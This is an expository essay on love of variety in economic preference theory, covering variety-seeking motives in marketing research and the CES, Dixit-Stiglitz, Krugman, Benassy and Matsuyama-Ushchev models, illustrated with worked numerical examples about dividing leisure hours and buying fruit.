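# Love of Variety in Economic Preference Theory

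## What economists mean by a love of variety

Economists use "love of variety" to mean a preference for several different things over more of the single best one. Most people have some of it. They eat different dinners through the week, and they try a new town on holiday even when last year's was good. Variety here means the number of distinct goods or experiences that someone consumes. But a baker who adds another kind of loaf takes on another recipe and bakes a smaller batch of each, and somebody has to judge whether shoppers gain enough to make up for that. In *The Economics of Product Variety*, a survey of the field, Lancaster (1990) found that every problem about the best amount of variety involves weighing the gain from more kinds against the saving from making a lot of one kind.

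Why people want variety is a harder matter. Economists and marketing researchers have given several answers, and the answers predict different behaviour.

### Utility, and a person who does only one thing

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Suppose someone has six free hours to divide among three activities. An hour of swimming is worth 5 units of utility, an hour of reading 4 and an hour of cooking 3. The simplest utility function multiplies the hours by these values and adds the results. Six hours of swimming then come to 30, and two hours of each activity come to 24. Each hour moved from swimming to reading loses one unit, and each hour moved to cooking loses two, so the best plan is to swim for all six hours. Swimming for all six hours would still be best if reading were worth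 4.99.

Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit adds. In this example, another hour of swimming adds 5, whether it is the person's first or sixth. A person is indifferent between two options when they have the same utility, as do four hours of swimming and five hours of reading, which are both worth 20. The rate at which the person would trade swimming for reading never changes, so on a graph of swimming hours against reading hours, all the plans worth 20 lie on a straight line.

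Now suppose that each further hour of the same activity is worth one unit less than the hour before. Swimming brings 5, then 4, then 3, while reading starts from 4 and cooking from 3. The best six-hour plan is three hours of swimming, two of reading and one of cooking, for a total of 22. Six hours of swimming would bring only 15. The last hour of each activity adds 3, and another hour of any of them would add only 2, so no swap can improve the plan. This pattern, called diminishing marginal utility, produces a mix of activities even though the rule contains no term for variety.

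When values fall like this, a mix of two equally good plans is at least as good as either of them. Economists call such preferences convex, or strictly convex if the mix is better. Assuming strict convexity means assuming a preference for variety. Lancaster points out that, at some prices, a combination of several goods will then be better than every combination of fewer goods that costs no more. He thought this reasonable for broad groups such as food and clothing but was doubtful about brands, because the same assumption, taken literally, implies that each shopper would buy every brand on the shelf at some set of prices. The best-known model in the field, which Dixit and Stiglitz published in 1977, goes further, and Lancaster reads it as implying an insatiable taste for variety.

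### At one moment or over time

Shoppers can get variety at one time, by putting four flavours of yoghurt in one basket, or over time, by buying a single flavour each week that differs from last week's. Berné Manero and Martínez Caraballo (2008), in *El Comportamiento variado del consumidor*, a Spanish review of the marketing literature, credit Edgar Pessemier with the terms structural variety, for a set of alternatives, and temporal variety, for a sequence of choices. QUT's *The role of shopping orientation in variety-seeking behaviour* uses the terms portfolio variety, for a single trip, and sequential variety, for the change from one purchase to the next.

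The two need different mathematics. Puig (2023), in *Taste for variety*, defines variety seeking as the tendency to alternate between products to experience diversity over time, and points out that the standard model of choice over time cannot accommodate it. That model adds up the utility of each period, with the weight falling by a constant percentage from one period to the next. Suppose the swimmer chooses one activity every evening. If an evening of swimming is worth 5 regardless of what happened the evening before, swimming is the best choice every evening. Giving next week less weight doesn't change this, because it reduces the value of swimming, reading and cooking by the same percentage.

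Diminishing marginal utility within the day does not explain variety from one day to the next either. A person whose enjoyment falls hour by hour but resets each morning will choose the same three-two-one mixture every day. The problem is the assumption of time separability, which holds that the value of an experience does not depend on what came before or after it. Puig concludes that economists should relax this assumption.

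### One person or a whole population

Suppose that 600 people each have six hours to spend at a leisure centre, which records 1,800 hours of swimming, 1,200 of reading and 600 of cooking. Each person might have swum for three hours, read for two and cooked for one. But the totals would be the same if 300 people swam for all six hours, 200 read and 100 cooked. In that case nobody has a taste for variety, and the variety in the totals comes entirely from differences between people.

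Lancaster begins his survey by noting that demand for variety may come from a taste for diversity in a person's own consumption, from differences in taste between people, or from both. Economists have modeled each source. Some models use a representative consumer, a single imagined buyer whose demand equals that of the whole market and who therefore buys some of everything on sale. In a model by Perloff and Salop, which Lancaster describes, each buyer instead attaches a fixed money value per unit to every brand and buys only the brand whose value most exceeds its price. The values vary at random across a large population, so every brand has buyers. Real markets mostly fall in between. Lancaster knew of few, if any, in which individuals consume every available brand, and of many in which they buy more than one.

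Which story is true hardly affects the leisure centre's timetable, but it matters a good deal to the people. If the 300 swimmers have the constant values of 5, 4 and 3, a manager who gives each of them the average day of three, two and one cuts each swimmer's total from 30 to 26.

### For its own sake or as a means

People also switch products for reasons unrelated to liking change. A household may buy a different wine because guests are coming, the shop has run out of the usual bottle, or another one is on offer. *Variety seeking behavior* (McAlister and Pessemier, 1982) provides the standard classification. It separates derived varied behaviour, in which people change because the alternatives serve some other purpose, from direct varied behaviour, in which the change itself brings utility. Berné Manero and Martínez Caraballo list the motives for each. Different occasions of use, changes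 in what is on sale, running out at home and promotions are extrinsic motives and lead to derived behaviour. The wish for novelty and boredom or satiation are intrinsic and lead to direct behaviour. McAlister and Pessemier also counted a need to express one's identity among the intrinsic motives.

The classification addressed confusion among researchers, some of whom had treated brand switching as inexplicable while others had tried to explain it. McAlister and Pessemier argued that the two traditions were converging. *Inercia y búsqueda de variedad como factores explicativos del comportamiento de elección*, Antón Martin's Spanish review of the same models, describes this convergence. The early probabilistic models treated each purchase as a draw from fixed odds, and later ones gradually added variables to explain those odds.

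van Trijp (1995), in *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, made the distinction sharper. In his model each alternative has a long-term value, which is stable, and a variety value, which depends on what the person consumed last. The person switches when the sum of the two is higher for some other alternative. Van Trijp calls this true variety seeking only when the variety value decides the matter. If boredom has knocked two units off swimming, leaving it at 3, and the person goes to read instead for 4, that is true variety seeking. If the pool is shut, it is derived behaviour, although a diary of the week would look the same. He names three processes that can move the variety value: boredom with the item itself, satiation with one of its attributes (sweetness, say), and curiosity about something else.

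Wanting change for its own sake can be hard to distinguish from being tired of a particular thing. Someone who has tired of swimming may want to do something else only because he has temporarily stopped enjoying it. In a review, Antón Martin finds the literature split on this point. Some researchers attribute variety seeking to saturation with particular attributes, which wears off if the person avoids them for a while. Others attribute it to an attempt to keep a balance among the attributes consumed. Moshe Givon argued in a 1984 paper that people get satisfaction from the act of changing, whichever brands they change between. These explanations imply different choices, because on Givon's account a switch has value even when the old favourite is as enjoyable as ever.

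Thirteen years after McAlister and Pessemier, Kahn's *Consumer Variety-Seeking Among Goods and Services* (1995) reviewed the reasons for seeking variety and the measures and predictive models that marketing researchers had proposed. Zhang (2022), in *Variety-Seeking Behavior in Consumption*, summarizes Kahn as distinguishing three motives: satiation and the need for stimulation, the external situation, and uncertainty about future preferences. Under the third motive, people choose variety as a hedge. For example, a traveller with no liking for change may still pack four different novels for a fortnight because she does not know what she will feel like reading.

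Shoppers can also value a store's variety as a means to an end. According to *The Variety of an Assortment*, they value a varied store because they are more likely to find what they want there. When their tastes are unformed or changing, they also value it because they can learn what exists and keep their options open. Even a shopper with one fixed favourite could want a wide assortment, because it is more likely to include that favourite. Experimenters have since tried to separate these motives.

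### Satiation, habit and the last choice

Satiation is the fall in enjoyment that comes from having recently consumed something. *Is variety the spice of life* describes an experiment by Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman in which people heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. Their enjoyment had dropped markedly after the sixth playing. Recovery is the return of enjoyment during a break. To describe satiation or recovery, economists let today's utility depend on a stock of past consumption that decays over time. *Everything in Moderation* notes a drawback of this approach, which is that the analyst needs to know the stock's initial size and rate of decay.

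Habit formation works the other way. Past consumption increases how much a person wants to consume now or changes what kind of consumption he wants, so someone who has read every evening for a year misses it when he stops. Lu and Yang (2017) write that, with products people spend time experiencing, consumers may tire of certain attributes and look for something new, or get hooked on familiar features and want more of the same. *Modeling Inertia and Variety Seeking Tendencies in Brand Choice Behavior* starts from psychological theories in which the same person repeats choices at some times and switches at others, depending on his past choices.

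State dependence is a causal effect of the last choice on the present one. Positive state dependence, or inertia, makes a buyer more likely to choose the same brand again, while negative state dependence, or variety seeking, makes the buyer less likely to do so. Heterogeneity means lasting differences in taste between people or households. State dependence and heterogeneity are easy to confuse in data, since a family that buys the same coffee forty weeks in a row may do so out of inertia or because it likes that coffee best.

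### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what a given utility function implies, including exactly how someone with that function would divide six hours, but not that anyone has it.

Experiments can establish causes because the researcher changes one circumstance, such as the gap between two playings of a song, holds the others constant, and attributes the difference in choices to the change. Van Trijp had reservations about the experiments and questionnaires of his day. Many recorded what people said they would choose rather than what they actually chose, and a controlled setting leaves out much of what competes with the desire for variety in ordinary shopping.

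Purchase records capture ordinary shopping on a larger scale than any laboratory can. Gullo, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Variety-Seeking and Time of Day*, analysed millions of supermarket purchases and found that the same household buys less variety in the morning than in the evening. Lasting differences between households cannot explain this result, because the comparison is within a household. But purchase records don't show why people bought what they did. Van Trijp complained that many models of purchase histories could distinguish repeat buying from switching, but not true variety seeking from derived variety seeking. He instead used a large consumer panel that recorded people's reasons for switching brands along with their purchases. People switched for variety's sake more often in product categories they cared little about and in those they bought largely for pleasure.

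In the example with falling values, a person who loses the option of cooking can still reach 21 by splitting the day between swimming and reading, so cooking is worth one unit to him, while the all-day swimmer would lose nothing. Economists estimate this kind of loss in money from how spending changes when a price changes or a new product arrives. One useful figure is the reservation price, the lowest price at which a consumer buys none of a good. The further it lies above the actual price, the more the consumer gains from having the good on sale. These estimates require an assumption about the form of the utility function, and much of the argument over them is about that assumption.

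### A taste for variety as a written objective

An objective is a formula whose value someone tries to make as large as possible. A simple way to include a taste for variety is to add a bonus for every distinct activity in the day. With the earlier constant values of 5, 4 and 3 and a bonus of 3 units per activity, the best plan changes from six hours of swimming, which now scores 33, to four hours of swimming, one of reading and one of cooking, which scores 36. But the new plan contains only the smallest amounts of reading and cooking that earn the bonus, and if the hours were divisible, a minute of each would be enough.

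A count also depends on who draws up the list, since front crawl and breaststroke could be counted as one activity or two. Van Trijp had the same difficulty with real products. Researchers have to decide whether the alternatives are flavours of yoghurt or kinds of dessert, and their decision affects how much variety seeking they find. He also found that existing measures of varied consumption fell into two distinct groups. Some measures reflect only whether the product changed, while others take account of how much its attributes differ.

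A formula with diminishing marginal utility avoids the token minute but repeats the same mixture every day. One with satiation and recovery would make the person alternate, returning to the pool once he had recovered. One that mixed activities as a hedge against uncertain tastes would stop mixing once the uncertainty cleared up, and one that added together the interests of 600 people with different favourites might let each of them do a single thing for life. All of these formulas can yield variety in some sense, but which of them, if any, describes what people want when they want variety?

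## Theory: convex preferences and the constant-elasticity function

### Convexity

Most economic models of variety descend from Dixit and Stiglitz's 1977 paper, *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*. Dixit and Stiglitz included no special term for variety in their utility function, arguing that ordinary convex preferences already make variety desirable. In their example, a consumer who is indifferent between one unit of the first good, (1,0), and one unit of the second, (0,1), prefers half a unit of each, (1/2,1/2), to either.

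Preferences like these are strictly convex. Suppose they are also symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels on the goods makes no difference. Thisse and Ushchev (2016) point out in *Monopolistic competition without apology* that the consumer then strictly prefers the whole range of available goods to any part of it. With three goods, for example, the bundles (3,3,0), (3,0,3) and (0,3,3) are equally good by symmetry, and strict convexity makes their average, (2,2,2), better than any of them. So a consumer with these preferences buys some of every good if all the prices are equal.

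All of this assumes that the consumer can have the average and get some use from it. A consumer can easily buy half a litre each of two juices, but someone who is indifferent between two cars does not want half of each. Lancaster attributes such cases to the goods, some of which people can't combine, rather than to the preferences. Driving the two cars in alternate weeks would be variety over time, which convexity does not explain.

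Convexity also does not determine how much better the mix is. Many models assume that total utility is a sum, u(x₁) + u(x₂) + …, with the same function u for every good and diminishing marginal utility. For such sums, Thisse and Ushchev measure the relative love for variety as −x·u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ is marginal utility and u″ is the rate at which it changes. This is the percentage fall in marginal utility when the amount of that good rises by one percent. If u(x) = x, the measure is zero and only the total quantity matters. For most functions, it depends on how much of each good the consumer already has.

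### The constant-elasticity function

The CES function is the case in which that measure is the same at every quantity. For n goods in amounts x₁ to xₙ, it is

V = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1.

The inner power makes each further unit of a good add less to the sum than the one before. The outer power returns the sum to the original scale, so that doubling every quantity doubles V. At ρ = 1, V is the total quantity. Dixit and Stiglitz kept ρ above zero so that consumers could do without some of the goods. If ρ is zero or below, V is zero whenever any good is missing.

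To see where the elasticity comes from, consider someone dividing a budget among the goods. In the best division, the last pound spent on each good adds the same amount to V, since otherwise moving a pound would help. The marginal utility of good i is proportional to xᵢ^(ρ−1), so xᵢ^(ρ−1)/pᵢ must be equal for all goods, where pᵢ is the price. Rearranging for any two goods gives

xᵢ/xⱼ = (pⱼ/pᵢ)^σ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ).

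If σ is 5, a one percent rise in the relative price of apples lowers purchases of apples relative to pears by about five percent. The same holds for every pair of goods, at any level of consumption. The relative love for variety is 1−ρ, or 1/σ, so consumers value variety less when goods are closer substitutes.

Now let all n goods have the same price p, and let the consumer spend E on them altogether. Symmetry and convexity imply equal amounts, so x = E/(np). The sum inside the bracket is n·x^ρ, and therefore

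V = (n·x^ρ)^(1/ρ) = n^(1/ρ)·x = n^(1/ρ − 1)·E/p.

Since ρ = (σ−1)/σ, the exponent 1/ρ − 1 equals 1/(σ−1), which leaves

V = n^(1/(σ−1)) × E/p.

The first factor is the gain from spreading purchases over n varieties, and the second is the total quantity the budget buys. Doubling the number of varieties with the same spending multiplies V by 2.00 at σ = 2, 1.19 at σ = 5 and 1.08 at σ = 10.

The percentage gain from doubling the number of varieties is the same whatever the starting number. A shopper with σ = 5 gains 19 percent when a second breakfast cereal joins the first, and 19 percent again when the selection grows from 1,000 cereals to 2,000. Lancaster objected to this insatiable taste for variety. The formula also fixes the strength of that taste at 1/(σ−1), so σ alone determines both how readily people substitute and how much they gain from more varieties. Economists have since written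 functions that separate the two.

### Activities that are not equally good

Symmetry is convenient, but people rarely like everything equally. Take again the six free hours and the three activities worth 5, 4 and 3 an hour, and multiply each activity's hours by its value before applying the powers:

V = ((5x₁)^ρ + (4x₂)^ρ + (3x₃)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

An hour spent on one activity is an hour taken from another, so the best plan makes their marginal utilities equal. For an activity with value a, marginal utility is proportional to a^ρ·x^(ρ−1). Setting these equal makes the hours proportional to a^(ρ/(1−ρ)), which is a^(σ−1). At σ = 2 the hours are in the same ratio as the values, 5 : 4 : 3, and at σ = 5 the ratio is 625 : 256 : 81.

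| σ | Swimming | Reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% (2 h 30 min) | 33% (2 h) | 25% (1 h 30 min) |
| 5 | 65% (3 h 54 min) | 27% (1 h 36 min) | 8% (30 min) |
| 10 | 87% (5 h 15 min) | 12% (42 min) | 1% (3 min) |

As σ rises, the plan approaches six hours of swimming, which was best when the values simply added up. The choice of σ also changes the value of the day. Six hours of swimming has a V of 30 at any σ, but the best mixed day has a V of 33.4 at σ = 5 and 72 at σ = 2, even though no hour of any activity is worth more than 5 on its own. An analyst who picks σ = 2 for convenience is therefore assuming a very strong preference for mixing.

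The percentages don't depend on the length of the day. With sixty hours the person would do ten times as much of each activity, and with one minute he would still do all three. In the earlier example with falling values, someone with a single hour spends it all swimming, because the first hour of cooking is worth only 3. In the CES function, marginal utility rises without limit as the amount of an activity approaches zero, so the best plan includes at least a little of every activity with a positive value. If a fourth activity worth 0.1 an hour were added, the best plan at σ = 5 would give it about two thousandths of a second.

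### Why the model needs a fixed cost

If new varieties are free, V always rises with n, so there is no best number of varieties. At σ = 5, six hours divided equally among a million equally good activities would be worth about 32 times as much as six hours of one of them, even though each activity would get only roughly a fiftieth of a second.

The same tendency is present in any sum of identical functions with diminishing marginal utility and u(0) = 0, but the total gain can be limited. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), six hours of one activity yield 1.00, six activities of an hour each yield 3.79, and sixty activities of six minutes each yield 5.71. The total never reaches 6, however many activities share the six hours. Under this function the relative love for variety shrinks to zero as the amount of each activity does, whereas under CES it stays at 1/σ and V grows without limit as activities are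 added.

What stops the process is a cost for each variety that does not depend on how much of it people consume. Say that starting any activity takes six minutes, for changing clothes or finding the book, and that all activities are equally good. With T hours and a set-up time of F, the person now maximizes

n^(1/(σ−1)) × (T − nF).

Increasing the number of activities by one percent raises the first factor by 1/(σ−1) percent and lowers the second by nF/(T − nF) percent. These effects balance when nF = T/σ, so the person should spend a fraction 1/σ of the day on setup, such as changing clothes and finding books. The best plan is 30 activities of six minutes each at σ = 2, 12 of 24 minutes at σ = 5, and six of 54 minutes at σ = 10.

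Krugman (1980), in *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade*, obtained the same expression for a whole economy. The number of goods equals the labour force divided by the product of σ and the labour needed to set up one good, and the output of each good is proportional to that set-up labour. As the set-up labour approaches zero, the output of each good also approaches zero and the number of goods grows without limit. Lancaster made the general point that, without economies of scale, it is best to custom-make everything for each person.

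### The 1977 model

Dixit and Stiglitz asked whether a market would produce the right number of varieties. Economists had mostly thought it would produce too many. Edward Chamberlin's 1933 analysis showed competing firms, each with its own version of a product, operating below the scale at which average cost is lowest, and economists usually concluded that fewer, larger firms would waste less. Stiglitz (2017), in *Monopolistic competition, the Dixit–Stiglitz model, and economic analysis*, pointed out that this conclusion ignored the fact that each firm had some control over its price because people valued the differences between their products.

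The model has a total of 1 unit of a single resource, which can represent people's time. Part of it goes to a group of similar products and the rest to everything else. Each product takes a fixed amount F of the resource to set up, plus c for every unit made. Utility depends on everything else and on the group's V. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that people always spend half their income on the group, and that F = 0.01 and σ = 5.

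Each firm makes one variety. With many varieties on sale, a single firm's price has a negligible effect on the group, so a firm that raises its price by one percent loses about σ percent of its sales. Its most profitable price is therefore c·σ/(σ−1), which here is 25 percent above c. The margin over running cost is 1/σ of the price, or 20 percent.

New firms enter as long as there is a profit to make, and stop when the margin only just pays for setting up. Revenue per firm is then σF, or 0.05. The group's total revenue is 0.5, so the market has room for

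n = 0.5/(σF) = 0.5/0.05 = 10 varieties.

A lower set-up cost increases the number of varieties but leaves their price unchanged. If F fell to 0.005, there would be twenty varieties, each sold at the same price as before and produced in half the quantity. Stiglitz counts this among the model's main insights.

Is ten the right number? Dixit and Stiglitz first compare it with the best that a planner could do if every firm still had to cover its own costs. A higher margin pays for more set-ups but leaves people with a smaller total quantity. In the example, with c = 1, the planner faces choices like these:

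| Margin as a share of price | Varieties | Total quantity | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.45 | 0.673 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.40 | 0.711 |
| 30% | 15 | 0.35 | 0.689 |

The best margin is 20 percent, the same margin the firms choose. For general σ, the planner chooses the margin m to maximize m^(1/(σ−1))·(1−m), and the maximum is at m = 1/σ. So for any σ, the market matches what Dixit and Stiglitz call the constrained optimum.

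A planner who could tax people directly and hand the proceeds to firms would do better. This is the first best. Firms would then charge only c, and taxes would pay for the set-ups. Dixit and Stiglitz show that output per firm is the same as in the market, (σ−1)F/c, or 0.04 in the example. After the tax, people have 1 − nF to spend and put half of it into the group, where it must pay for n × 0.04 of running costs:

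0.5 × (1 − 0.01n) = 0.04n, so n = 0.5/0.045 = 11.1 varieties.

(The model allows a fractional number of varieties.) The group now uses 56 percent of the economy's resource instead of 50, because its customers no longer pay a markup that the rest of the economy doesn't charge. But the improvement is equivalent to only about 0.7 percent more income in this example, and it doesn't involve the larger firms that Chamberlin's followers had recommended. Lancaster concluded that Chamberlin understated the benefits of variety and that Dixit and Stiglitz overstated them.

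Michael Spence had published a similar model a year earlier, in which utility is linear in spending on everything else, so a single industry can be studied by itself. Krugman applied the framework to international trade. If two identical countries open their borders, each person can buy twice as many different goods, while output per firm and the wage in terms of any one good stay the same. V rises by 19 percent when σ = 5. All of the gain comes from variety, which Krugman called "an unsatisfactory result". He thought that in reality having more goods would make them closer substitutes, so firms would also grow, and he wrote that he had used a constant elasticity because it was much easier to work with. The background paper for his 2008 Nobel Prize names demand for variety, economies of scale and monopoly power as common to his work on trade and geography.

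### When the market and the optimum part company

The match between the market outcome and the planner's choice depends on symmetry and constant elasticity. Stiglitz advises anyone who derives an efficiency result from the model to "take it with a grain of salt".

Symmetry rules out differences in demand like the one Dixit and Stiglitz describe between opera and football. A few people want opera intensely and would keep buying tickets if the price rose, while football has a large audience that would shrink. Opera gives its audience a large surplus, meaning value beyond what they pay, but a theatre that charges everyone the same price can't collect much of it. The market may therefore fail to support an opera house that is worth having. It may also settle on the wrong group of products. If two groups are rivals, the first product from the better group has to compete alone against the whole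 established range, so the better group may never become established.

Dhingra and Morrow (2012), in *The Impact of Integration on Productivity and Welfare Distortions Under Monopolistic Competition*, found that under CES the market is efficient even when some firms are more productive than others. However, Thisse and Ushchev report that with several CES industries, the market is efficient only if σ is the same in all of them, and that otherwise too much labour goes to the more competitive ones. Bilbiie, Ghironi and Melitz (2008), in *Monopoly Power and Endogenous Product Variety*, put the total efficiency loss at 2 percent of consumption in a calibrated model that also included changes in markups over time. Behrens, Mion and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Gap Between Equilibrium and Optimum under Monopolistic Competition*, used French and British data in a model with many industries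 and estimated the loss at about 6 to 10 percent of GDP. Both figures come from models with particular utility functions, so neither is a direct measurement of waste.

The constant elasticity matters for a different reason, which is that it makes two opposite effects of entry cancel. Spence had noticed that a new firm ignores both. It takes customers from existing firms, which makes entry look more valuable to society than it is. It also gives its own customers more value than they pay for, which makes entry look less valuable than it is. When utility is a sum of identical functions v(x), a firm that sells x earns an amount proportional to x·v′(x) and contributes v(x) to utility. Under CES the ratio of the two is always ρ, so every firm collects the same fraction of what it contributes, 80 percent at σ = 5, however much it sells, and the two effects cancel. If the ratio rises with x, firms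 gain by growing beyond the best size and the market has too few of them; if it falls, the market has too many. Thisse and Ushchev show that among additive functions only CES makes the effects cancel whatever the costs and the size of the market.

Dixit and Stiglitz suspected that there would usually be too few varieties. Like Krugman, they expected goods to become closer substitutes as their number grew, and they illustrated this with the functions v(x) = (k + mx)^j, for which it happens when k is above zero. Behrens and Murata (2006), in *Gains from trade and efficiency under monopolistic competition*, also let the elasticity vary but proved the opposite, that too many firms operate at too small a scale. Thisse and Ushchev reach the same conclusion for the exponential function used above, 1 − e^(−x).

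Much of this disagreement comes from a constant in the utility function. Suppose an economy has 30 units of labour, all used to make one group of products. Setting up a variety takes one unit of labour, and so does each unit of output. Let the utility from consuming x units of a variety be v(x) = √(1 + x), which belongs to Dixit and Stiglitz's family of functions. The market produces ten varieties and two units of each. But v(0) is 1, so every variety on sale adds 1 to utility even if nobody consumes it, and the best plan is to set up thirty varieties and produce nothing. Subtracting the 1 gives v(x) = √(1 + x) − 1. Marginal utility is unchanged, so consumers make the same choices from any given set of varieties and the market still produces ten. The best plan, however, is now 7.5 varieties with three units of each. Since the constant doesn't affect what people buy from a given set of varieties,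 we can't tell from data on those purchases whether it belongs in the function.

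## Theory: how much variety is worth when it is separated from substitution

### Benassy's extra parameter

Under CES, shoppers who readily swap apples for pears must also gain little when a shop starts to stock plums, because σ determines both. In *Taste for Variety and Optimum Production Patterns in Monopolistic Competition*, Benassy (1996) objected that Dixit-Stiglitz models tie the taste for variety to firms' market power in a "close but arbitrary manner". Market power is a firm's ability to charge more than its running cost, and in those models it also depends only on σ.

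His remedy was to multiply the CES function by a power of the number of goods on sale:

V = n^(ν − 1/(σ−1)) × (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When a total quantity X is split equally among the n goods, the CES part comes to n^(1/(σ−1))·X. The powers of n then combine to leave

V = n^ν × X.

The parameter ν measures the taste for variety, and the modeller can set it independently of σ. Ordinary CES with σ = 5 has ν = 0.25.

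For any given set of goods, the new factor is a fixed number, so it does not affect how people divide their spending or the prices firms charge. In the earlier economy, where people spend half their income on a group of products, setting up a variety costs 0.01 and σ is 5, the market supplies ten varieties whatever ν is. If each firm must still cover its own costs, the best number of varieties depends only on ν, because the planner's best margin is now ν/(1+ν) instead of 1/σ.

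| ν | Gain from doubling the varieties | Varieties in the market | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −7% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 25 |

So the market produces the right number of varieties in the 1977 model only because CES sets ν equal to 1/(σ−1). Coto-Martínez, García-Alonso and Levine (2005) added foreign trade to Benassy's model in *Taste for variety and optimum product diversity in an open economy* and found the market outcome inefficient there too.

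Oddly, the extra factor counts all the goods on sale, including any that nobody buys. Let σ be 5 and ν be zero, and suppose a shopper buys ten apples when apples are the only fruit in the shop. V is 10. If nine other fruits arrive and she still buys ten apples, V falls to 5.6. She therefore buys one of each fruit, which brings V back to 10 and leaves her exactly as well off as before the new fruits arrived. It is hard to see why fruit she doesn't buy should make the apples worth less to her. If ν were above 0.25, the unbought fruit would make them worth more.

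The factor does not affect what people buy from a fixed range of goods, so estimates of ν have to come from other data.

### Two measures of a shopper's preferences

*Love-for-Variety* (Matsuyama and Ushchev, 2023, revised 2025) examines whether the two properties can be separated without letting unsold goods affect the shopper. It considers ordinary convex preferences that are symmetric and homothetic. Homothetic means that someone whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. The paper defines two measures, both taken when all n goods have the same price.

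Substitutability, S(n), is the percentage fall in purchases of one good when its price alone rises by one percent. When all prices are equal, it is also the elasticity of substitution between any two goods.

Love for variety, L(n), is the percentage gain in utility from a one percent increase in the number of varieties, with the total quantity fixed. Convex preferences make L(n) positive, so it can be negative only if the model includes something like Benassy's factor.

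Under CES, S(n) is σ and L(n) is 1/(σ−1), and neither changes with n. Matsuyama and Ushchev show that substitutability can also be constant under other preferences and that a higher S does not always mean a lower L, though some economists had assumed otherwise. They summarize symmetric homothetic preferences in general as "almost anything goes".

S(n) describes how a shopper responds when a price rises slightly from its present level. But the benefit of having a good at all depends on her demand curve from the present price up to the price at which she would stop buying it. Two demand curves can have the same slope at the present price but completely different shapes at higher prices, and symmetry and homotheticity do little to prevent this.

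Suppose a woman spends half her fruit budget on fruit for salads and half on fruit for juice. In a salad she finds the fruits quite distinct, with an elasticity of 2. In juice she can hardly tell them apart, and the elasticity is 8. Matsuyama and Ushchev prove that for preferences built this way S is the average of the two elasticities, which is 5, and L is the average of the two values of 1/(σ−1):

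L = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/7 = 0.57.

Doubling the number of fruits raises her utility by 49 percent. An economist who observed an elasticity of 5 at equal prices, unchanged as more fruits became available, might reasonably conclude that she had CES preferences with σ = 5 and estimate the gain at 19 percent. If the elasticities were 1.1 and 8.9, their average would still be 5, but doubling the number of fruits would multiply her utility by 33. For mixtures of this kind, 1/(S−1) is a lower bound on L, and L has no upper bound.

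Larger price changes would reveal the mistake. If pears became very expensive, she would stop putting them in juice long before she stopped putting them in salads. Her remaining purchases would respond less and less to further increases, whereas under CES the response would be constant.

### When the taste for variety declines

Like Lancaster, many economists find it implausible that doubling the range always brings the same percentage gain. To get a declining gain, Matsuyama and Ushchev add a restriction. They study three families of preferences in which a shopper's sensitivity to a good's price depends on only one number, namely that price divided by an average that takes account of all the other goods. (CES belongs to all three families, which otherwise don't overlap.)

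In these families, adding varieties at the going price lowers the average, which affects demand for any one good in the same way as a rise in its own price. So if shoppers become more sensitive to a price as it rises (Marshall's second law of demand), they also become more sensitive as varieties are added, and S(n) rises with n. Matsuyama and Ushchev prove that L(n) must then fall, although L(n) can also fall without S(n) rising everywhere.

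They also prove that, within the three families, L(n) is below 1/(S(n)−1) exactly when L(n) is declining. So the CES formula overstates the value of variety here, whereas it understated it for the woman with the salads and juice. The difference comes from the upper part of the demand curve, where purchases fall faster under Marshall's second law than under CES as the price rises, so consumers lose less if the good disappears.

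Matsuyama (2024), in *Homothetic Non-CES Demand Systems with Applications to Monopolistic Competition*, reports that for one of the families, H.S.A. (homothetic single aggregator), Marshall's second law is also enough to make the market supply too many varieties. This supports Behrens and Murata against Dixit and Stiglitz, who suspected that the market would usually supply too few.

A common alternative to CES within this family is the translog function, for which

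S(n) = 1 + γn and L(n) = 1/(2γn),

where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.4, substitutability at ten varieties is 5, the same as for CES with σ = 5. But L(10) is 0.125 instead of 0.25, and it halves every time n doubles. The table gives the total gain for a shopper who starts with ten varieties at a fixed common price.

| Varieties increase from 10 to | Gain under CES, σ = 5 | Gain under translog, γ = 0.4 |
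|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 78% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 216% | 13.2% |
| any number | no limit | never more than 13.3% |

### Why a reservation price puts a limit on the gain

The translog shopper has a finite reservation price, which Matsuyama and Ushchev call a choke price. With ten fruits at £1 each, she would stop buying any one of them if its price alone rose to about £1.28. The CES shopper has no choke price and would keep buying a little of the fruit however much it cost.

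A finite reservation price is enough to limit what new fruits could be worth. Suppose the shop adds a million new fruits at £1.28 each. The shopper buys none of them, so she is as well off as before. If the ten old fruits also go up to £1.28, she can only be worse off. Cutting every price from £1.28 to £1 then lets her buy 28 percent more, which raises her utility by 28 percent if her preferences are homothetic. So new fruits at £1 cannot be worth more than 28 percent to her, however many are added. Under the translog function the true limit is lower, at 13.3 percent, because the 28 percent figure does not subtract what she loses when the old fruits go up.

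The argument requires a reservation price. Matsuyama and Ushchev prove that, in their three families, the gain from adding ever more varieties is limited if and only if there is a reservation price. As the range grows, a smaller price rise is enough to make a shopper give up a variety. With a hundred fruits on sale, the translog shopper would give up any one of them after a price rise of only 2.5 percent.

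In Krugman's model of two identical countries with CES preferences, the gain from trade at σ = 5 is 19 percent whether each country made ten goods or a hundred before trade. With the translog function, the gain is 6.4 percent if each made ten and 0.6 percent if each made a hundred. Matsuyama and Ushchev conclude that CES may grossly overestimate what a country gains from trading with a very large partner.

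Both columns of the table assume a shopper with S(10) = 5, so her reaction to a small price change at ten varieties would not reveal which column applied to her. An economist would need to know how she behaves at prices far above today's, which shops rarely charge.

### Counting the same thing twice

All these functions depend on n, so the problem of who draws up the list of goods arises again. Dixit and Stiglitz wrote that under symmetry the number of goods matters but their labels are "immaterial".

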